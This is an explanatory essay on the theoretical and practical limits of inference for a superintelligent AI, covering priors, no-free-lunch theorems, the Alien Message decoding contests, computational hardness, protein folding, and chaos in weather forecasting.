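The no-free-lunch theorems show that all prediction methods are equally accurate when averaged over every possible history, which might seem to rule out good priors. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives an example. Every morning for three days, someone predicts whether their oatmeal will be tasty, using only the record of earlier mornings. There are 8 possible histories and 128 possible prediction methods. Every method is right on all three days in one history, wrong once in three histories, wrong twice in three, and wrong every time in one. Averaged over the eight histories, each method is right half the time, even one that always bets against the pattern so far.

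The average treats the eight histories as equally likely, which assumes that a fair coin decides each breakfast. After two tasty mornings, a third tasty one is then exactly as likely as a bad one, so no method could learn anything. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore say this assumption makes learning impossible from the outset. They still accept the more modest lesson that any method that goes straight from data to conclusions must have a bias toward some patterns.

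Hutter considers data generated by random programs instead of random data. A fair coin produces 1,000 zeros in a row with probability 2^(−1,000). If a 30-bit program prints zeros forever, a computer that runs coin tosses as its program prints them with probability at least 2^(−30). Random programs produce regular worlds far more often than random data do, and a preference for simplicity helps in regular worlds. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) similarly argues that real problems share a lot of structure, which the biases of neural networks fit well. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) makes the more guarded claim that one can justify a learning method relative to a set of assumptions, but never absolutely.

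A sharper result, which doesn't rely on averaging, is that no machine anyone could build will learn every computable pattern. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published it in 1963, and Sterkenburg gives a short proof. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can construct a sequence by calculating the predictor's forecast before each digit, then choosing a digit to which it gives a probability of at most one half. The sequence follows a computable rule, but the predictor never learns it.

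This rules out a universal learner, but it is a weak argument against a very good one. The sequence that defeats a predictor comes from a program that contains the whole predictor and outputs the opposite of each prediction. If the predictor is complicated, the sequence is likely to be complicated too, and there is no reason to expect the laws of physics to match a sequence constructed to defeat one particular predictor.

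### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

The guarantees for Bayesian learning assume that the prior gives the truth some weight, which game theorists call a "grain of truth." If it doesn't, more data may not help.

Suppose a coin is fair, but a reasoner considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 75 percent of the time or that it lands heads 25 percent of the time. Each head triples the odds of the first hypothesis, and each tail divides them by three. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails will typically differ by around 100, which favors one hypothesis by about 158 bits and leaves the reasoner practically certain of something false. With more tosses, the evidence will eventually favor the other hypothesis, and the reasoner will become just as certain of that one, which is also false. Someone who ignored the data and always said 50 percent would make better predictions.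 Statisticians call this failure inconsistency under misspecification.

In any computable world, Solomonoff induction has the true hypothesis on its list, because the list contains every computable hypothesis. Hutter notes that this covers all of today's valid theories of physics. Sterkenburg answers that the computability of nature is still an assumption that is hard to evaluate. AIXI, an agent based on Solomonoff induction, isn't itself computable, so a world that contains a second AIXI is not among the first one's hypotheses.

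A real machine can represent far fewer hypotheses than the ideal reasoner, so the truth will often be missing from its list. A physicist in 1890 who considered only classical theories could have weighed the evidence perfectly and still settled on a false account of the atom. A false theory can still be useful. Engineers use Newton's theory to send spacecraft to other planets, though it is strictly false. The danger is that the machine will become too confident in its best hypothesis, because posterior odds compare the hypotheses only with one another. A cautious reasoner would also check whether that hypothesis predicts as well as it should, and look for new ones if it doesn't.

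### How small a good prior can be

The human genome is evidence that a good prior doesn't have to be large or exotic. It contains six billion bits, or about 750 megabytes. In the discussion of *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, one reader argued that this limits how much built-in knowledge a newborn can have. Yet children learn to recognize objects and speak a language from far less text than today's language models use, so a prior that makes such learning possible can fit within 750 megabytes.

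The essay's author objected that DNA is only the input to a complicated process. A cell has to read it and a womb has to nourish the result, and both contain information that the genome doesn't. Another reader multiplied the genome's size by a generous ten to allow for this and still got less than 10 gigabytes, which mostly persuaded the author. Since much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain, the prior may well be smaller than even the 750 megabytes.

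But a small prior may be very hard to find. There are about 2^6,000,000,000 possible genomes of this length, and evolution needed billions of years of births and deaths, which were in effect its data, to arrive at ours. Another reader noted that people invented language, so languages suit the brains that learn them. Quantum mechanics wasn't designed to suit human brains, and for most of history people had no correct theory of the atom, even though they had the same genome that lets a child pick up grammar in a few years. The argument shows that an AI could learn everyday things from much less data than current systems use, but it is weaker evidence about new physics.

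### Human records as a prior

An AI doesn't have to repeat evolution's search, because it can start from what people have written down. Hutter proposes this as a practical answer to the problem of choosing a description language. The reasoner puts all existing scientific knowledge before the new data and predicts how the whole string continues. A difference of a few hundred bits between two languages hardly matters when the string is trillions of bits long. What the reasoner believes after learning from the existing records becomes its prior for the new observations.

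Written records can greatly shorten the description of a theory. Without them, a reasoner might need hundreds or thousands of bits to spell out general relativity. A reasoner that has read the textbooks can refer to the theory by name, which takes about 23 bits to pick it from a catalog of ten million named ideas. Bridge rules also become shorter, because the records describe cameras, planets and apples at length.

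Records shorten the description of a theory most when people have already had its ideas. A new theory may still need a short or a long description, depending on how much the records help. Einstein could borrow curved geometry from the mathematicians, and what remained was short enough for him to work out. Nineteenth-century books offered much less preparation for the concepts that quantum mechanics needed. Records also preserve mistakes, so a machine that had learned its chemistry from books of the 1750s would have started with a strong prior in favor of phlogiston.

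An AI that starts this way has already learned from a lot of data, including the results of every published experiment. The defensible version of Yudkowsky's claim is that a superintelligence would need little *new* data. Anyone who holds it must assume that the missing theories can be stated briefly given the existing records, that the machine can express those theories or good approximations to them, and that existing observations already favor them over their rivals.

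People who expect a superintelligence to wait for new data must also make assumptions. They could assume that the important truths are so far from anything already recorded that even a very good prior leaves hundreds of bits to find. Or they could assume, as Kelly does for theories of aging, that the leading theories all predict the existing data equally well. The theorems about bad priors and the no-free-lunch theorems support neither assumption, because they don't establish which prior a machine trained on human knowledge would have. Kelly's assumption is easier to test, since researchers can list the surviving theories in a field and check whether any published result distinguishes them.

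## Getting from raw signals to facts about the world

Even a very good prior over the laws of physics is no use to a reasoner that can't tell what its data represent. A webcam supplies only numbers, with no labels for objects, color, position or time. In Yudkowsky's story on Read the Sequences, people who see the repetitive opening of a message first suspect that it gives instructions for decoding what follows, but it is actually the start of a picture.

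In 2022, an online discussion of claims like Yudkowsky's became a long argument about how much anyone could learn from an unlabeled file. One participant, the optimist, thought a patient programmer could reconstruct a three-dimensional scene from a photo's bytes, and then work out the physics of light from that scene. The main skeptic, who had experience reverse engineering undocumented formats from examples, thought that in most real files a person could find patterns but not learn what they represented.

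### From bytes to a scene

The optimist's example was a file of 1,572,864 bytes, each a number from 0 to 255. The values nearly repeat every 3 bytes, and the triplets nearly repeat every 1,024 triplets. Since 1,572,864 is 1,024 × 512 × 3, the file could be a grid of 512 rows and 1,024 columns with three numbers in each cell. The numbers in a cell tend to rise and fall together, so they might measure related things, such as the brightness of red, green and blue light.

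Data can support this sort of guess very strongly. Suppose the correct row length lets a compressor predict each value from the one directly above, saving half a bit per byte. Over the whole file, that adds up to about 786,000 bits of evidence for the correct length over a wrong one.

The step to three dimensions is less certain. The optimist proposed using a ray tracer to fit the grid. A ray tracer is a program that draws a scene by following a line from a viewpoint through each cell to whatever shape lies behind it. This takes geometry but no physics, and a basic version fits in 35 lines of code. A red sphere between a green plane and a blue one, lit by a bright lamp, would look much like an apple falling onto a lawn. A flat drawing of a red circle and two rectangles would be simpler, but it would have to describe the circle's shading separately, whereas in the three-dimensional scene the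 shading follows from the position of the lamp. Details the scene still failed to explain, such as colored fringes along the edges, would suggest what to add next.

Critics called this absurd, because only a mind that had grown up among solid objects would think to try a ray tracer. The optimist answered, much as Yudkowsky had, that a projection of simple shapes should be among the first million ideas about what a grid might encode. Neither side could prove its point, because the ranking of hypotheses depends on the language used to describe them.

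Another participant raised the more practical objection that describing a realistic scene in full detail might take more bits than an ordinary compressed photo. The optimist accepted that the whole approach would fail in that case, and added that the lossless photo compressors people use don't seem to model scenes at all. That may only be because saving 500 bits isn't worth the expense of running a cluster of graphics chips.

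### Structure without meaning

The skeptic's main example was a megabyte of telemetry, a stream of sensor readings from a machine. An ordinary zip program can shrink it, so it has structure. Someone might notice that a similar group of four bytes appears every 20 bytes. But those bytes could be one number or two, and they could represent a distance in meters or a raw voltage that engineers convert to a temperature with a table.

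The skeptic thought that nobody could settle such questions from the file alone. This is too pessimistic about some of them:

| Question | What a long record can show |
|---|---|
| How long is each record? | Similar values recur at a fixed interval. |
| Which byte of a number comes first? | In a slowly changing number, the least significant byte changes most often. |
| Can a four-byte number be negative? | If so, reading it as always positive makes it leap from 0 to about 4.3 billion when it crosses zero. |
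| Is a pressure in kilopascals or pounds per square inch? | Nothing, because both units fit the data equally well. |
| Which conversion table applies? | Nothing from that sensor alone, if every table gives plausible readings. |

The same signal can correspond to very different facts depending on the conversion table. A thermocouple measures temperature by the small voltage between two metals. If its reference end is at 0°C, a reading of 4.1 millivolts corresponds to about 100°C for the common type K and about 78°C for type J. A million more readings might not show which type the machine contains. Statisticians call this a problem of identifiability, which concerns whether any amount of a given kind of data could single out the true hypothesis.

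Missing units hinder a search for laws less than the skeptic's examples suggest. Jupiter is about 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, and takes about 11.9 times as long to orbit it. The cube of 5.2 and the square of 11.9 are both about 141. Under Kepler's law, the cube of a planet's distance is proportional to the square of its orbital period. This relationship holds in any units, so a reasoner could find it without knowing whether the distances were in miles or kilometers.

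An unknown conversion table is a bigger problem. If the table applied to the recorded distances could be any increasing function, every law in which more distant planets take longer to orbit would fit equally well. A reasoner could still favor the simplest combination of table and law, but that preference would come from its prior.

### Camera files

The optimist's argument starts from a plain grid of colors, but the skeptic pointed out that few image files store one. JPEG and PNG files are compressed, and most video formats store frames partly as changes from other frames. Professional cameras save "raw" files whose undocumented formats vary between models, and several manufacturers encrypt parts of them. In a typical sensor, each light detector sits behind a single red, green or blue filter, so software has to fill in the two missing colors at every point.

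Trying every possible format would take far too long. The skeptic counted 39,711 ways to divide 64 bits among four color channels, and 595,665 among five. But nearly all of these are divisions no engineer would choose, such as 1, 1, 1 and 61 bits. A reasoner that tried equal divisions first would start with 16 bits for each of four channels.

Defenders of Yudkowsky's story added that AI developers normally give their models plain pixel values to make learning easier. That is a fair reply about real AI systems, though it means people have already done this part of the work. The optimist also conceded that no intelligence could read well-encrypted data without the key.

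People who reverse-engineer file formats for a living usually experiment as well as study the file. They type a known date into the program that writes the file and see which bytes change, or they alter a byte and read the error message. To decode a camera's raw format, they photograph a white wall or a checkerboard. These are small interventions, since people set a variable instead of only observing it. Some gaps remain even then, and the skeptic described formats in which a certain byte must have a fixed value, such as 203, for reasons nobody has discovered.

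### The Alien Message contest

The argument led another reader to organize a test, the Alien Message contest, in the summer of 2022. The public had two weeks to find the exact process that generated a 16,760-byte file. Solvers could work together, and they finished in two days.

The file contains 2,095 numbers of eight bytes each. The hidden program starts with 1.3, 2.1 and −0.5, then works through its own list from the beginning. If the next two unread numbers, *x* and *y*, both lie between −2 and 2, it adds *xy* + 1, *x* − *y* and *y* − *x* to the end of the list and moves on two places. Otherwise, it adds *x*/2 and moves on one place. The first few steps are:

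| Numbers read | Numbers added |
|---|---|
| 1.3 (2.1 is too large to pair with it) | 0.65 |
| 2.1 | 1.05 |
| −0.5 and 0.65 | 0.675, −1.15, 1.15 |
| 1.05 and 0.675 | 1.70875, 0.375, −0.375 |

The program stops after 1,000 steps.

Solvers began by looking for regularities. One cut the file into 64-bit blocks and found that the last six bits of each block always matched one another, which suggested that 64 bits was a natural unit. Another read each block in the standard format computers use for decimals, and every value fell between about −4 and 4.2. The first few values were suspiciously tidy. Solvers then noticed that some numbers were half of an earlier one, and that others came in pairs such as −1.15 and 1.15. One person found the remaining rules by experimenting with the numbers, then wrote a program of under 500 characters whose output matched the file exactly. An ordinary zip program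 had only shrunk the file to about 10,000 bytes.

One solver also found a misleading coincidence involving the mathematical constant *e*, about 2.718. Similar blocks lay at positions whose ratio was very close to 2/*e*, or 0.736, but the program doesn't use *e*. The ratio reflects how often the program happened to read two numbers instead of one. In 1,000 steps it read 1,546 numbers while its list grew to 2,095, and 1,546/2,095 is 0.738.

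The organizer took the result as evidence for the power of intelligence, but thought the puzzle had been too easy. The organizer regretted using a standard number format, which every solver's computer already used. This also disappointed the skeptic, who had excluded standard formats from the original argument. It seems the less serious flaw, since an outsider might need only a few dozen bits to specify the format, and the file contains 134,080 bits.

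The bigger problem is that the file recorded everything the program did, while scientists usually have a few noisy measurements of a much larger system. If the organizer had published only every tenth number, no solver could have seen both factors of any product, because they are always next to each other in the list. Measurement errors would have hidden the tidy decimals and ruled out an exact match.

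### Two harder files

*Challenge: A Much More Alien Message* offered a harder file soon afterward. Its hidden program is about as long as the solution to the first puzzle and uses only whole-number arithmetic, logic and lists, but it takes nearly ten minutes to run. The puzzle was meant to show that even fairly simple programs are extremely hard for people to reconstruct. Nobody had posted a solution there by May 2024, and none seems to have appeared since.

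The two programs have similar description lengths, so length can't explain the different outcomes. In the first puzzle, every number after the first three was a simple function of one or two earlier numbers, and solvers could test part of a rule on a few entries. Most of the second program's computation probably leaves no trace in the file, which would give solvers no partial successes to build on. The lack of a solution is only weak evidence that the second puzzle is too hard to solve, though, because one reader suspected that many people had used up their enthusiasm on the first puzzle.

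The skeptic's own test file came closer to the original dispute. It was a photo of bismuth, a metal that forms rainbow-colored crystals, disguised as data from an alien sensor. The skeptic stored each point as a 24-bit number, simulated a camera's color filters, added random noise, and split the result into seven-bit groups, each ending in an error-check bit. A solver worked out all of this, and also noticed faint square blocks in the image and concluded that it had once been a JPEG, which the skeptic hadn't checked. The skeptic had badly underestimated how easy the image would be to see, since it was recognizable even to someone who read the file with the wrong group size.

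However, the best compressed version of the file, at about 712,000 bytes, contained no model of the scene, though the optimist had predicted that it would. About 465,000 of those bytes recorded the noise, and the rest described the image without representing crystals or light. The solver thought that a three-dimensional model might start to reduce the total size with dozens or hundreds of photos from different angles, but not with one. A reverse image search was enough to identify the subject, because the picture was a stock photo.

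### A Sign in Space

People have searched for alien radio signals for more than 60 years, but Franck Marchis, an astronomer at the SETI Institute, said researchers had never really considered what decoding one would be like. Smithsonian Magazine's *Could You Decode a Message From Aliens?* quotes him and describes A Sign in Space, an art project that rehearsed the experience. The artist Daniela de Paulis composed a simulated alien message with a programmer and an astronomer. On May 24, 2023, a European spacecraft orbiting Mars transmitted it to Earth, where three observatories recorded it.

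According to the European Space Agency's *Alien signal decoded* (2024), a community of 5,000 volunteers took ten days to extract the message from the radio data. Scientific American's *Can You Decode an Alien Message?* explains how they did it. The recording was 4.8 gigabytes, but the volunteers knew exactly when the signal would arrive. They compared it with the spacecraft's earlier transmissions and found an unusually large packet of data. After a week of filtering, they had an image of white dots in five clusters. The image was 8.2 kilobytes, less than two millionths the size of the recording.

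Decoding the image took much longer. Volunteers suggested that the dots were a star map, Morse code or molecules, and one software engineer thought he saw a number system that counted from one to five. By August the volunteers were pursuing about 30 approaches. One told Scientific American that it was hard to tell whether a pattern was real or he was projecting it.

Ken Chaffin, a retired software developer, and his daughter Keli eventually solved it. An article on the shopping site Galaxus says they ran the data as a cellular automaton, like the one Yudkowsky's humans consider, and spent thousands of hours on simulations. The dots moved around the grid and at one point formed five diagrams. The Independent's *Remember the ‘alien’ signal sent by Mars orbiter?* reports that the diagrams contained blocks of 1, 6, 7 or 8 pixels, the atomic numbers of hydrogen, carbon, nitrogen and oxygen. The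 diagrams showed five amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. De Paulis received the solution on June 7, 2024.

Chaffin told ScienceAlert that the answer was "absolutely obvious" to him and to a chemist friend, and he had good reason to be confident. Four different block sizes chosen at random from 1 to 10 would match those four elements once in 210 tries, so the match is worth nearly 8 bits of evidence. The way the blocks join into known molecules must be worth many more.

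People still disagree about what the message means. ESA quotes de Paulis as saying that the Chaffins found "the ingredients of the recipe" and that somebody now has to interpret it. She also says that she isn't interested in the solution, so there may be no right answer to find. This disagreement is weak evidence about a superintelligence's ability to do physics, because a physicist needs to know what a sensor measured and doesn't have to work out what anyone meant.

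### What senders and solvers had in common

Humans made all of these files for other humans to solve. One of the volunteers on A Sign in Space relied on this when he reasoned that messages are meant to be understood. The designers chose formats, numbers and subjects that they and their solvers already knew. The contests are good evidence that ordinary people can recover a hidden rule from a small, clean file under those conditions. They didn't test a solver that didn't know those conventions, or data that nobody had designed.

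Some common ground doesn't depend on culture. An atomic number counts the protons in an atom, so chemists anywhere in our universe could recognize the numbers 1, 6, 7 and 8. Drawing molecules as flat diagrams with blocks for atoms is a human convention, but a patient alien might work out what the diagrams represent. Yudkowsky's aliens are a harder case because they live under different physical laws and don't share our periodic table.

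Sharing the sender's physics doesn't guarantee that a receiver can interpret a message either. In 1974, astronomers used the Arecibo radio telescope to send 1,679 bits into space. Because 1,679 is the product of two primes, 23 and 73, the bits can form only two rectangles, apart from a single row or column. According to Science News, the picture looks like a random mess at any width but the right one. Yet when Frank Drake, the astronomer who composed the message, gave it to his colleagues for fun, none of them could interpret it, even though they shared his planet and profession.

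A sender can sometimes supply missing units through the signal itself. The astrophysicist René Heller set a similar puzzle in 2016 and later described it in *Decryption of messages from extraterrestrial intelligence using the power of social media* (2018). His invented aliens used 50 years as their unit of time. According to the published answers from the Planetary Habitability Laboratory (2016), the period of the radio wave would also have worked. Sender and receiver can both measure the wave, so it gives them a common clock. A file copied to a disk loses that clock unless someone also records the frequency.

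An AI trained on human records would have read the manuals for most cameras and the specifications of the standard file formats, so the skeptic's problem would already be largely solved for most data from human instruments. The AI would still need somebody to have recorded particulars, such as which thermocouple a technician fitted to one furnace. If nobody had, it would need to ask, or get someone to test the sensor in boiling water.

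Human formats also limit how much information there is to decode. A reader of *Challenge: A Much More Alien Message* pointed out that most of these formats keep just enough to satisfy human senses. A stereo recording reduces the sound in a room to two channels, and a photo keeps only three numbers for the color of each point. An AI that understood these formats perfectly would still need new measurements to recover much of what they leave out.

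## How much computation near-ideal inference would take

There can be enough data to identify the right theory long before anyone can find it. Suppose a law of nature takes 300 bits to write as a program. About 300 bits of evidence, or thirty observations worth ten bits each, would make it a serious candidate. But there are 2^300 programs of that length, or about 2 × 10^90, which is far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. The evidence needed grows in proportion to the program's length, while the computation needed to try every program doubles with each extra bit.

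Even a computer that tests a billion billion programs per second soon falls behind:

| Length of program | Evidence needed | Programs of that length | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 bits | 30 bits | 10^9 | A billionth of a second |
| 60 bits | 60 bits | 10^18 | 1 second |
| 80 bits | 80 bits | 10^24 | 2 weeks |
| 100 bits | 100 bits | 10^30 | 40,000 years |
| 300 bits | 300 bits | 2 × 10^90 | 6 × 10^64 years |

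Faster hardware barely changes this, because a machine a million times as fast could search programs only 20 bits longer in the same time. Grover's algorithm, a search method for quantum computers, needs roughly the square root of the usual number of steps, but searching 300-bit programs would still take about 10^45 steps.

A lack of computation is a different obstacle from a lack of data. No amount of thought will reveal how many fingers a stranger is holding up behind their back, because the thinker has no evidence. By contrast, someone who has 256 bits of a message in both plain and encrypted form has more than enough evidence to single out the 128-bit key of a standard cipher. An ideal reasoner would know the key at once, but a real superintelligence would need about 11 trillion years to test every key at the speed in the table, so it would have to find a weakness in the cipher.

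Scientists rarely search so blindly, because they can often test a theory one part at a time. If a 300-bit program has 15 parts of 20 bits each, and each can be checked against the data separately, finding them all takes at most 15 × 2^20 trials, or about 16 million. The solvers of the first Alien Message puzzle worked this way. This doesn't work on a good cipher, because a key with one wrong bit produces the same sort of gibberish as a random key. Physics has mostly been easier than that. Einstein, for example, could start from a theory that was nearly right.

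### What the ideal reasoner gets for free

No finite amount of computation can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly. Some programs print the data so far and then run forever without printing another digit, and Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no algorithm can always tell which ones. A computer can run more and more programs for longer and longer, adding up the weights of those that have printed the right digits. The total approaches the true value, but nobody can tell how close it is. Hutter's bounded version of AIXI avoids the problem by considering only programs up to a chosen length ℓ and running time *t*. It needs about *t* × 2^ℓ steps for every action, so at 300 bits the numbers are the same as those in the table.

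The ideal reasoner also knows every consequence of what it believes, a property philosophers call logical omniscience. Probability theory requires this because a mathematical truth holds under every hypothesis and so must have a probability of 1. For example, a perfect Bayesian who has learned the rules of chess already knows whether White can force a win.

Real reasoners have to work out what follows from what they already know, and a calculation can teach them as much as an observation. In November 1915 Einstein calculated that his new equations predicted the shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known about since 1859, and this convinced him more than anything else had. An ideal reasoner would have counted the shift in favor of the equations as soon as it considered them, but Einstein couldn't do so until he had done the calculation. AI's recent proofs in mathematics also come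 from working out the consequences of what was already known.

This helps the case for a superintelligence that needs little new data, since the scientific literature presumably has many consequences that nobody has worked out. But some consequences take an enormous amount of computation to work out, including the experimental results that Amodei's critics would calculate from the known laws of physics. An exact quantum description of 300 interacting particles, each with only two possible states, can take 2^300 numbers. Chemists use approximations instead. The running time of one of the most accurate standard methods grows with about the seventh power of a molecule's size, so a molecule twice as large takes about 128 times as long. Faster methods leave out some of the forces, and chemists usually need experiments to learn which omissions matter for a new kind of material.

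### Hard in the worst case

Inference can be hard even when the reasoner knows exactly how a short list of variables are related. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables, with arrows for direct influences and a table of probabilities for each variable. A medical network might link 100 diseases to their symptoms. Each disease is present or absent, so there are 2^100 combinations, and calculating the chance that a feverish patient has malaria may mean adding up the probabilities of an enormous number of them.

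*Computational complexity of Bayesian inference*, an overview from the French national research agency CNRS, lists proofs that most of the main inference problems are NP-hard or worse. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. No known method quickly solves every case of an NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists think none exists.

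Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. The proof turns a logic puzzle, with many yes-or-no unknowns and a list of conditions they have to meet, into a network. Each unknown becomes a fair coin, and a final variable is true only if the coins meet every condition. That variable has a probability above zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Anyone who could always calculate the probability quickly could therefore also quickly determine whether any such puzzle is solvable.

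Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximate inference is NP-hard too. Suppose a method always comes within 0.49 of the true probability, and we use it to estimate the probability that the first coin is heads, given that the coins meet all the conditions. If the coin lands the same way in every solution, the true probability is 1 or 0, so the estimate must be on the correct side of one half. If it is heads in some solutions and tails in others, either choice works. Fixing the coin on the side the estimate favors therefore always leaves at least one solution, if there were any to begin with. Repeating this for each remaining coin gives a complete solution.

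Princeton LIPS's *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* considers drawing random samples from the posterior instead of calculating probabilities. For some distributions, a computer can probably draw samples quickly even though it can't calculate the probabilities efficiently. A reasoner might then be good at imagining plausible worlds without knowing how plausible each one is. But sampling is still hard in the worst case, because a few hundred samples would be enough to estimate a probability to within 0.49, and even that rough estimate is hard to compute in the worst case.

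The usual reply is that the difficulty of the worst cases is a poor guide to that of typical ones. Logic puzzles of the kind in Cooper's proof are NP-hard, yet engineers who check chip designs routinely solve such puzzles with millions of unknowns, because real chips have a lot of structure. In one model of how people guess each other's goals, inference is hard in general when someone has many goals at once, but becomes manageable if one combination of goals is much more probable than the others. Strong evidence can therefore make an answer easier to find as well as more certain, but it doesn't always. In the encryption example, one key has nearly all of the probability, yet finding it is still infeasible.

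### Protein folding as a test

Protein folding is a good test of this reply because people made predictions about it before anyone knew the answer. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. If each of 100 links could take three positions, the chain would have about 5 × 10^47 possible shapes. In the 1990s, computer scientists proved that finding the shape with the lowest energy is NP-hard even in very simplified models.

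Yudkowsky recalls that in 2008 people told him not even a superintelligence could solve protein folding. He thought it was the hardest step in his own scenario, and he had argued only that an AI could predict how some specially chosen, unusually predictable proteins would fold.

There was already reason to expect the shapes of real proteins to be easier to predict than the worst case. Many proteins fold in less than a second, which is too little time to go through every possible shape, and evolution tends to eliminate chains that get stuck while folding. Whatever makes a chain fold reliably might also make its shape predictable.

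In 2020, AlphaFold 2, a system from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, predicted most of the protein structures in a blind competition about as accurately as laboratory methods measure them. It predicts a protein's shape without simulating the folding. It compares the protein with its relatives in other species and looks for amino acid positions that tend to change together. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often survives only alongside a matching mutation in the other, so positions that change together are probably neighbors. AlphaFold 2 learned to turn these clues into shapes by training on about 170,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank, where experimenters have deposited their results since 1971. At a commonly quoted average of $100,000 each, those structures cost about $17 billion to produce.

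Yudkowsky thinks this should make skeptics distrust their own style of argument. Reasoning from the difficulty of the general problem would have ruled out AlphaFold, which is nowhere near a superintelligence. In 2023 another skeptic objected that AI was nowhere near predicting how proteins interact, and AlphaFold 3 predicted many such interactions the following year. These cases are a strong reason not to treat an NP-hardness proof as a forecast. They are weaker evidence that the next hard problem will also have a shortcut, because people remember protein folding for the very reason that someone found one.

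An ideal reasoner who knew quantum mechanics and a protein's sequence would not need any experimental structures to predict how the protein folds. AlphaFold 2 used data to avoid that calculation, which was too large for anyone to carry out. The humans in *That Alien Message* do the reverse, using long thought to make up for scarce data. People who stress the need for data can point out that AlphaFold 2 had decades of experiments to learn from, and that it becomes much less accurate when a protein has fewer than about 30 known relatives.

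A stronger system might have needed fewer structures. In 2011, researchers used Anton, a specially built supercomputer, to fold 12 small proteins by simulating the forces between their atoms. Each step of such a simulation covers about a millionth of a billionth of a second, so a fold that takes a thousandth of a second requires about a trillion steps. The formulas for the forces also relied on laboratory measurements, though far fewer than 170,000 structures. The choice between data and computation therefore depends partly on which is easier to obtain. Nobody has an archive of molecular machines, which is a problem for arguments that AI could design them with a shortcut similar to learning from known protein structures.

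### Chaos and the value of precision

Chaos, one of the limits on Amodei's list, constrains even a forecaster who knows the laws and has unlimited computing power. If errors grow exponentially at a rate λ, the forecast stays useful for a time of about

$$T\approx\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}$$

where ε is the error in the first measurement and Δ is the largest error the forecaster can tolerate. Measuring ten times more precisely adds 2.3/λ to the forecast, however precise the measurement already was.

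*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), an essay for the research group AI Impacts, uses this to argue that performance on some tasks has a low ceiling even for a mind with unlimited cognitive ability. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) works out the essay's example, in which a ball bounces between three round disks on a flat, frictionless table. Each disk has a radius of 2 centimeters, and the disks stand 5 centimeters apart.

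If the ball arrives slightly off its expected line, it hits the curved edge of the disk at a slightly different angle. The bounce doubles the difference in angle, and the gap widens as the ball travels to the next disk. The error grows by a factor of at least 2 × 5/2, or 5, with every bounce. An error the size of an atom therefore reaches 2.4 centimeters after 12 bounces, which is enough for the ball to miss a disk completely. The formula gives the following limits for less precise measurements:

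| Error in the ball's starting position | Bounces before the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 0.1 millimeters | 3.3 |
| A thousandth of a millimeter | 6.2 |
| A millionth of a millimeter | 10.4 |
| The width of an atom | 11.9 |

Improving the measurement a millionfold, from a tenth of a millimeter to the width of an atom, extends the prediction by fewer than nine bounces. Quantum uncertainty then prevents further progress, because measuring the position more precisely makes the velocity less certain. This argument is convincing for pinball because it depends on simple geometry and allows no shortcut.

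Chaos limits forecasts of averages less than forecasts of individual outcomes. Nobody can predict where the ball will be after 30 bounces, but a simulation can estimate how often it escapes within ten. Heninger and Johnson accept that such statistics can be predicted for simple chaotic systems, and they think a superintelligence might predict them better than people do. They add that in some systems the statistics themselves change unpredictably.

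### Forecasting the weather

The weather may have an even stricter limit than pinball, because small errors in it grow faster than large ones. Turbulence theory suggests that when the size of a disturbance halves, the time it takes to double falls to about 63 percent of what it was. If the last and largest doubling takes five days, the ones before it take 3.1 days, 2 days, 1.2 days and so on, and the whole series adds up to only 13.5 days, however small the initial error. Beyond some point, better measurements would add almost nothing to the range of a forecast. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect and have long put the limit at around two weeks.

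In *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues tested how close forecasts had come to that limit. They ran one of the best physics-based models from six starting dates, with initial errors a tenth of the usual size. In one case, the forecasts for day 15 differed from each other about as much as randomly chosen days from the same season. One predicted extreme cold over most of the United States and mild weather in northern Europe, where there was actually a severe cold spell. The researchers concluded that useful forecasts reached about ten days and that a tenfold cut in initial error would extend them by up to five days. idw's *The limits of weather forecasting* (2024) reports a similar estimate of four or five extra days if initial error is cut by 80 to 90 percent.

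Hurricane forecasts have recently improved a great deal without such a cut. According to Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026), its WeatherNext model's three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day ones. The company tested it on storms from 2023 and 2024 and found a similar gain for track, strength and extent of winds, equal to about a decade of normal progress. Zhang and colleagues had likewise found that official track forecasts gained almost a day per decade. The model has also done well on storms that formed after it was built. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that by September, WeatherNext's track forecasts for the 2026 season were more accurate than the US National Hurricane Center's in both the Atlantic and the Pacific.

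This is consistent with the mathematics of chaos, because a three-day forecast is well inside the two-week limit. The extra day seems to come mainly from better use of the available measurements. If errors in a storm's position doubled every two days, a forecaster would otherwise have to cut the initial error by about 30 percent to gain a day. The result is evidence against the claim that chaos would keep hurricane forecasts from improving quickly, since current methods may be far from the limit that chaos sets.

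The model also needed nearly 20 terabytes of data on the global atmosphere and records of almost 5,000 storms. eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that Dan Brown of the National Hurricane Center told AFP that physics-based models provided the baseline on which the AI models trained. He also said that individual models can "wildly flip" their forecasts from one run to the next, and that specialists are still needed to judge a storm's current structure from aircraft and satellite data.

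### A shortcut that ignores detail

WeatherNext surprised scientists by doing so well with a map of the atmosphere in squares 28 kilometers wide, much coarser than the maps that specialized hurricane models use. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*. They argue that AI weather models forecast well partly because their training data leave out small, fast processes. The models learn how gusts and thunderstorms affect large weather systems on average, without tracking each gust and picking up the rapidly growing errors that come with it.

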